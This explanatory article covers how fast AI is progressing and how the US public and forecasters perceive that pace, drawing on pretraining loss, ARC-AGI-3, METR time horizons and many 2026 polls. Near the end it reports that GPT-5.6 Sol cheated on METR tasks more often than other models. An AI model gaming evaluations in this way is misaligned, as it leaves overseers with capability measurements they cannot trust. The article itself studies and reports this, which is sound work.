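# Public awareness of AI progress and researchers' sense of limited influence over its pace

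## What is meant by the pace of AI progress and by public awareness of it

The pace of artificial intelligence (AI) progress is how quickly the abilities of the best systems grow. Researchers measure it by giving successive systems the same tests. Most arguments about the pace involve two groups, the public and the researchers who build the systems. Members of the public encounter AI as users, workers and voters, and pollsters ask them whether it is developing too fast. Many of these researchers worry about the pace but say they can do little to slow it. How much the public knows about the pace and how much the researchers could change it are questions of fact, but both are easy to muddle because "pace", "awareness" and "influence" can each mean several things.

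### How companies build AI models, and how AI could speed that up

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that trains the most capable AI models of the day. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, outlines the training process. A company builds a large computer and uses it to "pretrain" a model. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of data, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Further techniques then draw out particular abilities. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 specialised chips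 running for 90 to 100 days.

People still do much of the work of AI research. They think up training methods, write code, run experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. Automated AI research means AI systems doing this work. It is also called recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. This definition is loose enough that a company can meet it with people in charge at every step. Pachocki reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for a process that runs entirely without human oversight, and thinks developers should avoid it.

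A feedback loop is the reason to expect faster progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a company that hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI gets the next model sooner, and that model does a larger share of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast the research gets harder. If one generation of models takes twelve months and each new model cuts the time needed for its successor by a quarter, the next two generations take nine months and just under seven. But if each generation also needs a third more work than the last, the two effects cancel and the interval stays at twelve months.

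AI research is only partly automated so far. OpenAI estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) doubled their completion rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

### Two measurements from 2026

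ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two people finished without having seen them before. To score a level, it divides the number of actions a capable human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. When the test launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

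By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78%, according to ARC Prize's results list. GPT-6 was at 99.95% in early September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% on 17 November. However, these figures are not all comparable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the September model. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's own system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the widely repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% mixed the two set-ups. The fair comparison is between 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

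The scoring rule makes the rise look more sudden than it was. A model that needs three times as many actions as a person gets 11%, and the testers stop a model at five times the human count, so a model could improve a good deal before its score moved at all. A test also can't measure further improvement once the best model scores 100%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

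Pretraining loss has no such ceiling in sight. OpenAI holds back some data that its models never see in training, in this case from its own program code, and checks how much probability a model put on each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th correct token, and N is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from roughly 37% for GPT-3.5 to roughly 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

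METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models so that the public and policymakers can follow the pace of progress. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes it as a team of about 30. It is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the three years before.

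Loss reflects only pretraining, so this does not mean that AI in general is improving seven times faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The slow stretch before 2026 was therefore slow only in pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models gained a great deal from later stages of training. He also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

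In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers another, plainer explanation for the bend, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so that two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. OpenAI's own account is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. Catching up still produces more capable models, but it undermines the assumption that the loss will keep falling at the 2026 rate.

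### What the companies report about their own speed

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI had written more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human involvement. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. This does not show that there was no speed-up.

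In an interview at the end of November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). His statement and the October finding can both be true, because Google had released further models since the October report, and AI can contribute to each new model without measurably shortening the research as a whole. But the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it included figures and Kavukcuoglu's remark, as reported, did not.

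Anthropic's case suggests the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and, Rodriguez recounts, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI doing research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. The pseudonymous sceptic nostalgebraist thinks that in late 2025 Anthropic simply got the same boost from training models to reason that OpenAI had got in 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*).

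Measures of the whole field also give different results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three metrics but not on a fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that ability at messy real work is growing much more slowly than benchmark trends imply. Because there is no single correct speed to compare the public's answers with, a fair question about pace has to name the test and the dates.

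### Four things that "public awareness" can mean

The simplest form of public awareness is having heard of AI. A pollster might ask, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence: a lot, a little or nothing?" Respondents describe their own exposure, so the pollster can't grade their answers as right or wrong.

Knowing what current systems can do is different, because questions about it have right answers. In March 2026, for example, the best AI systems could not finish the unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 in as few moves as a typical person. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, in the set-up adapted to OpenAI's system. Knowledge of what AI can do goes out of date within months, so a person who tried a chatbot once and gave up on it may be thinking of a system that no longer exists.

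Estimating how fast AI is improving requires comparing it at two or more points in time. Someone who started using an AI coding tool last month may know exactly what it can do but have no idea how it compares with last year's tools. A person's estimate of how fast AI is improving is called perceived pace. A question about it might be, "The best model scored 0.5% on this test in March. What did the best model score in September, in the standard set-up?"

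Finally, people judge whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. This judgement is an attitude, and people can hold it at almost any pace they perceive. One person may think progress is modest but still too fast, because a relative has lost work to AI. An investor may estimate the pace accurately and be delighted by it. A majority that answers "too fast" may therefore have underestimated the speed, overestimated it or never estimated it.

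Experts can also do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. The people at ARC Prize knew as well as anyone what AI could do in early 2026. Before the launch, they expected that AI would continue to need more actions than humans, but that difference lasted less than six months.

How well a poll represents a whole country depends on how the pollster found the respondents. A probability panel recruits by random sampling, for example by inviting people at addresses drawn from a postal list. Random selection lets statisticians calculate the sampling error. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, it is about three percentage points either way. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often join through online advertisements in return for small payments. The pollster then weights the answers so that the panel resembles the population in traits such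 as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that the pollster has not measured. One such trait, comfort with technology, matters in polls about AI because people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people. Probability panels have problems too, because many of the people invited never reply, but they start from a known sample.

### Concern, sense of influence and actual influence

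Researchers' concern about the pace is also easy to confuse with their sense of influence over it. Concern is how worried a person is about the pace, which a survey can measure with a direct question. Sense of influence is how much that person believes they could change the pace, as in the question "If you thought your employer was moving too fast, could you get it to slow down?" A researcher may be very worried but feel helpless, or may feel able to change the pace but see no reason to worry.

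Actual influence is harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened if the person had acted otherwise, which a questionnaire cannot establish. It also depends on what the person is trying to affect. A senior engineer might delay one project by refusing to work on it, without changing the employer's schedule or slowing rival companies. Pachocki, who holds one of the most senior research posts in the industry, published OpenAI's losses in an essay that called for limits that all developers would observe together. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft soon published a loss of 0.819 for its own model on the same data. The essay therefore had a visible effect on what another company disclosed, but showing that it affected how fast either company develops AI would require separate evidence.

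### Pacing and pausing

Proposals to slow AI down mainly call for either a pause, which temporarily halts some or all frontier development, or pacing, which deliberately limits its speed. Pachocki proposes a form of pacing in which developers would agree not to train models past a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. If the milestone took years to reach, the agreement would in effect pause pretraining for a company already at the limit, though the company could still improve its models by other means. Anthropic has raised this difficulty, according to Lorica. A cap on pretraining would give companies reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods for when the cap was lifted.

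## Opinion polls: what people say about the speed of AI development

Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast. In six national polls between January and September 2026, roughly 60% to 71% of respondents gave that answer, and no more than 8% said that AI was developing too slowly. The pollsters worded the question differently, and only some let people answer "not sure". All six polls covered only the United States.

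### The main polls of 2026

The largest of the six polls came from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington. In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults from its standing probability panel whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Another 'not sure' option was chosen by 16% of respondents.

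YouGov, which runs an opt-in panel, asked about the speed of AI development twice within a month for The Economist. On 9–11 May, it asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" People could answer only that it was moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov asked a new sample, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" Besides those two answers, people could choose "about the right pace" or "don't know" (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). YouGov (2026) published another result in late July.

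The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel on 24–28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and "a quarter" at about the right pace. The Associated Press's own story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives the last figure as 27%. The three percentages then add up to 99%, so hardly anyone can have answered "not sure".

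Six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly in a January Fox News poll, reported in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The question did not ask about AI's development.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Not sure (%) | Too fast, among people who gave a verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
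| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | about 60 | about 30 | 6 | about 4 | about 63 |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), 17–23 February | 5,119 adults, probability panel | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 | 75 |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 71 | 27 | 2 | not offered | 71 |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 74 |
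| YouGov, 25–27 July | 1,559 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 63 | 24 | 2 | about 11 | 71 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, probability panel | 64 | 27 | 8 | about 1 | 65 |

"About" marks a figure that the pollster rounded or that is the remainder after subtracting the other answers. The last column excludes respondents who gave no opinion.

### How wording and answer options change the result

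The share of people answering "too fast" was six points higher in the earlier of YouGov's two May polls than in the later one. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference is about five points, and chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that only the later poll offered a "don't know" option, which 12% of people chose. In the earlier poll, "right pace" was also five points higher and "too slowly" one point higher. If opinion didn't change in the three weeks between the polls, people without a firm view split almost evenly between "too fast" and "right pace" when they had to choose.

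But YouGov changed the question as well as the options, and YouGov (2026) calls the two questions only "similar". To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

The type of panel seems to matter less. Pew's February poll used a probability panel and found that 63% thought AI was developing too fast, while YouGov's late May poll used volunteers and found 65%. Both polls offered a noncommittal option. If volunteers' greater ease with technology makes them less likely to say AI is developing too fast, these polls don't show it, though a real rise in worry between February and May could have hidden the effect.

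Similar shares of respondents said AI is developing "too quickly" in the Pew (63%) and AP-NORC (64%) polls. Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and almost none of AP-NORC's did. Excluding the unsure answers widens the gap between the polls, with 75% saying "too quickly" in Pew's and 65% in AP-NORC's.

The share who wanted faster development also varied, from 8% in the AP-NORC poll and 6% in the Fox poll to 1% or 2% in the other four. AP-NORC and Fox both asked about AI in the United States, and naming the country may have made some people think of competition with China. The lack of a "not sure" option cannot explain the higher figures, because YouGov's early May poll had none either and its figure was only 2%.

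Attaching reasons to the answer options can change the result further. In December 2025, Fox asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage the risks of AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. Six weeks later, only six in ten of Fox's respondents said AI was moving too quickly. The word "careful" is easy to agree with, and the December question had no middle option, so anyone who thought the current pace was fine had to choose one of the two.

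### Whether opinion moved during 2026

Warnings about AI became much louder in September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), current and former employees of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote a blog post in favour of slowing down. Measuring whether this changed people's view of the pace would require the same pollster to ask the same question before and after, but YouGov's late May and July polls both came before September, and AP-NORC's came after the warnings.

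These polls can't safely be read as a trend, because AP-NORC asked a different question of a different kind of panel. The headline figures barely change (65%, 63% and 64%), but among people who gave a verdict the figures fall from 74% to 71% to 65%, which would mean that fewer people thought AI development was too fast just when the warnings were loudest. The same problem affects any comparison of Pew's 63% in February with YouGov's 71% in early May and the 65% three weeks later. Much of that rise and fall probably came from differences in the answer options.

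Pew has a better series on a related question. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 38% were more concerned than excited in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and 52% by summer 2023. The figure was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Concern jumped once and then stayed almost level for three years, while AI systems improved greatly. The question may be too coarse to show further change, since someone who goes from uneasy to terrified gives the same answer both times.

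Other pollsters did find that attitudes worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on an annual survey with Bentley University, found that 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found a larger rise in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55%. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so most of the increase may have come from people who were previously undecided. Both surveys came out before the September warnings.

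The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July, so differences between the two surveys are less likely to reflect a change in who was asked. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows no significant change in the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country (42%, then 40%) or in the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it (65%, then 68%). However, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

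### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, but the size of the gap varies widely. In early May it was 77% to 68%, according to YouGov (2026), and in late May 71% to 66%. In AP-NORC's September poll it was 76% to 54%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in September. By then President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. AP-NORC's question also mentioned the United States, which could have widened the gap if Republicans are quicker to think of competition with China. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating YouGov's question.

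The parties are closer on regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI, based on an online, non-probability survey of 5,154 adults.

Polls disagree on how views differ by age. Fox's January poll found people aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. Similarly, YouGov's late May poll found that 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older people. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over, and Fox's December poll found that under-30s leaned more towards caution, the opposite of its January result. The December poll offered staying ahead of China as the alternative to caution, which may appeal more to older voters.

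Differences between age groups are much clearer when pollsters ask about harm. In Pew's February poll, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points in a year, more than in any other age group. People can therefore expect AI to do a lot of damage without being especially likely to object to its speed.

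People who use AI more tend to be more hopeful about it. In the summer, 54% of Annenberg respondents who had not used AI in the previous month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The survey cannot show whether using AI reassures people or people who already like it use it more. Young people are an exception, because they use chatbots more than older people do but are gloomier about AI.

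Even so, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, against 71% of non-users, and about six in ten in both groups opposed new data centres in their area. Quinnipiac also found concern among people who felt they knew a lot about AI. Of those who said they knew "a great deal", 50% were very concerned and 12% very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said "hardly anything".

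### What people expect AI to do

People's views on specific harms give some idea of why they think AI is moving too fast. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the results of an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos on the risks posed by the growth of AI. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Human extinction was seen as a high risk by 33%.

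Jobs come up in almost every poll. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. People worry less about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities overall, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The ABC poll found a smaller gap between views of AI's effect on society and on respondents personally, with 57% calling it bad for society and 49% calling it bad for them.

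People also expect benefits, especially in medicine. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% thought AI would have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the summer survey, 6% expected a positive effect on privacy and 69% a negative one. Many people who think AI is developing too fast probably want some of its promised uses and distrust the others.

The extinction figures need particular care, because they depend heavily on the question:

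- In YouGov's late May poll, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die. Half disagreed and 28% were not sure.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters at about the same time, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- In mid-September, Politico and the research firm Public First found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, as The Blaze reports.
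- By early October almost three in four Americans feared that AI could threaten human survival, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

It is much easier to agree that AI "could threaten" survival than that everyone will die, so differences in wording may explain some of the apparent rise in fear across these polls. In the ABC poll, the last of them, 33% saw a "high risk", close to the 37% in Politico's poll who thought the risk at least significant. Fear may well have grown over the summer, but these polls cannot show by how much.

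### Control, trust and political priority

Pollsters ask about trust in governments and companies far more often than about people's sense of their own influence, so the best evidence on perceived influence is anecdotal. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, spoke to the Associated Press about the prospect of self-driving trucks and of AI turning on people, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview cannot show how common this feeling is. In YouGov's early May poll, 67% of respondents called voting an effective way to have a voice in government, which suggests that Americans do not feel powerless in general.

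Americans have little faith in the government to handle AI, however. In Pew's February poll, 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two polls, so many people were probably judging whoever was in office rather than the government's ability to regulate AI.

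Companies do little better. In the same Pew poll, 59% lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in Gallup's survey only 27% trusted businesses even somewhat to use it responsibly. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither political party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

Despite this distrust, 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and about eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. It is less clear what people want done about the speed of AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll of 2,051 adults, reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and many wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must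 develop AI faster than China. These goals are compatible only if China also slows down or if the United States has a large enough lead to give up some of it.

Support falls as proposals become more drastic. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. The share who wanted a pause is well below the share who say AI is developing too fast, so not everyone who gives that answer supports a pause. Some of them might prefer stricter rules or a slower pace.

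In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction but still left it off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who held that belief. They may think the danger is far off or that no politician can do anything about it, or they may not quite believe the answer they gave. The format also matters, because respondents can call human control of AI "very important" without giving up another issue, but naming AI among two top issues means leaving out something like prices or health care. The poll dates from before September, and AI may have moved up the list since then.

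### A verdict on speed rather than an estimate of it

Quinnipiac came closest to asking how fast people think AI is moving. In its March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. These answers depend on what each person had expected, which Quinnipiac did not ask, but unlike "too fast", they do not depend on whether the person approves. Someone who had expected almost nothing from AI could answer "faster" after a modest improvement, while an engineer who had expected a great deal might answer "about as fast" after very rapid progress.

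The "too fast" figures are even weaker evidence of how fast people think AI is advancing. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games rose sharply between March and September, but YouGov's figure for "too quickly" was 65% in late May and 63% in late July, and AP-NORC's was 64% in September. The polls would look the same whether the public noticed the acceleration and was no more bothered by it or missed it altogether.

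The answer "about right" is just as ambiguous. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI "progresses fast on its own" once it gets going, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". A pollster would probably record that view as "about right", but someone who thinks AI has hardly improved might give the same answer.

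## Forecasts and knowledge questions: how accurately the public judges AI progress

In spring 2026, the American public forecast almost as much AI progress by the end of the year as specialists did, but far less over the following decade. Forecasts test people's sense of the pace better than polls asking whether AI is moving too fast, because a forecast with a number and a date can turn out wrong.

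### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most useful forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project aims to map what experts and the public believe about AI's future abilities, adoption and effects. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics.

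The public group has about 1,400 members, most of them especially engaged participants from previous research. The institute weights their answers to represent the US population, but people who like taking long surveys about the future probably still follow AI more closely than the average adult. The real gap between the public and the experts may therefore be wider than LEAP reports.

In the first three waves, the median member of the public expected less progress than the median expert in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. But a low forecast can still be an informed one. Experts expected driverless cars to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 and the public expected 12%, but the superforecasters expected only 8%. Many of these questions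 also depend on how quickly people and businesses adopt AI, which can lag well behind AI's capabilities.

The questions in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, dealt more directly with AI's abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the main results. Panellists forecast when AI would match top professionals at nearly all desk work, how important AI would be by 2040 and whether it would make people better at thinking. They also answered two questions about METR's time horizon, and these forecasts are the easiest to check against later measurements.

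### How METR computes a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The AI itself is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each. The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

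METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by the b-th root of 4. The two can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

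The growth has been roughly exponential. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Growth since 2024 has been faster. *METR time horizons*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's update of November 2026 found no slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports a current doubling time of 3.6 months and says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

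The trend is more reliable than any single value. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could establish its upper limit. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, raises the more basic objections that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR drew its human testers from a small, unrepresentative sample of its peers. METR itself warns that its human times are probably too long because its testers lack the background knowledge of someone doing the same work in their own job. Exaggerating all the times by the same proportion would raise every horizon but not change the doubling time.

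### When each group expected eight-hour tasks

When Wave 8 opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, meaning that an AI could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert that long. Respondents were asked to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

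Getting from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings (log₂(8/1.5)). Dividing the time each group allowed by 2.4 gives the average doubling time its forecast implies. The table uses the midpoint of each forecast year.

| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time to end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time to 8 hours | 8 hours if the 2026 rate continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
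| Public | 3 hours | about 8 months | 2037 | about 4.6 years | around the end of 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | about 7 months | 2030 | about 21 months | September 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | about 7 months | 2028 | about 11 months | September 2027 |

For 2026, all three groups expected a doubling time close to METR's seven-month average. After that, the public expected the sharpest slowdown. If the horizon reached 3 hours at the end of 2026, the public's forecast of 8 hours in mid-2037 would mean a doubling about every seven years. Experts also expected a sharp slowdown, to a doubling in nearly three years, and superforecasters expected a milder one, to about 15 months.

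The public therefore seems to struggle with long-range extrapolation. People who expected the horizon to double in eight months did not carry that rate forward, perhaps because they underestimate exponential growth, as most people do in psychological experiments. Some may also have had good grounds for expecting a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. And if respondents saw the current value of 1.5 hours before answering, "3 hours" may have been a guess that the number would double, made with no growth rate in mind.

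The two medians also come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view. Suppose three people forecast 2, 3 and 5 hours for the end of 2026, and name 2037, 2028 and 2045, respectively, as the year for eight hours. The medians are 3 hours and 2037, but nobody gave both answers. We would need each person's pair of forecasts to work out how individuals extrapolate. Still, the public's two medians are so far apart that many people must have expected a marked slowdown.

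### What METR has measured since

A METR measurement passed the public's forecast for the end of the year before the survey had closed. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left. Naam puts the same model at 4 hours, which would have exceeded all three forecasts. Part of the jump may reflect gaps in the earlier data, since METR doesn't test every model and had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

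OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was harder to measure. It cheated on METR's tasks at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up (METR, 2026). eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The larger figure is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its tasks unreliable. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues used an expanded task set, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

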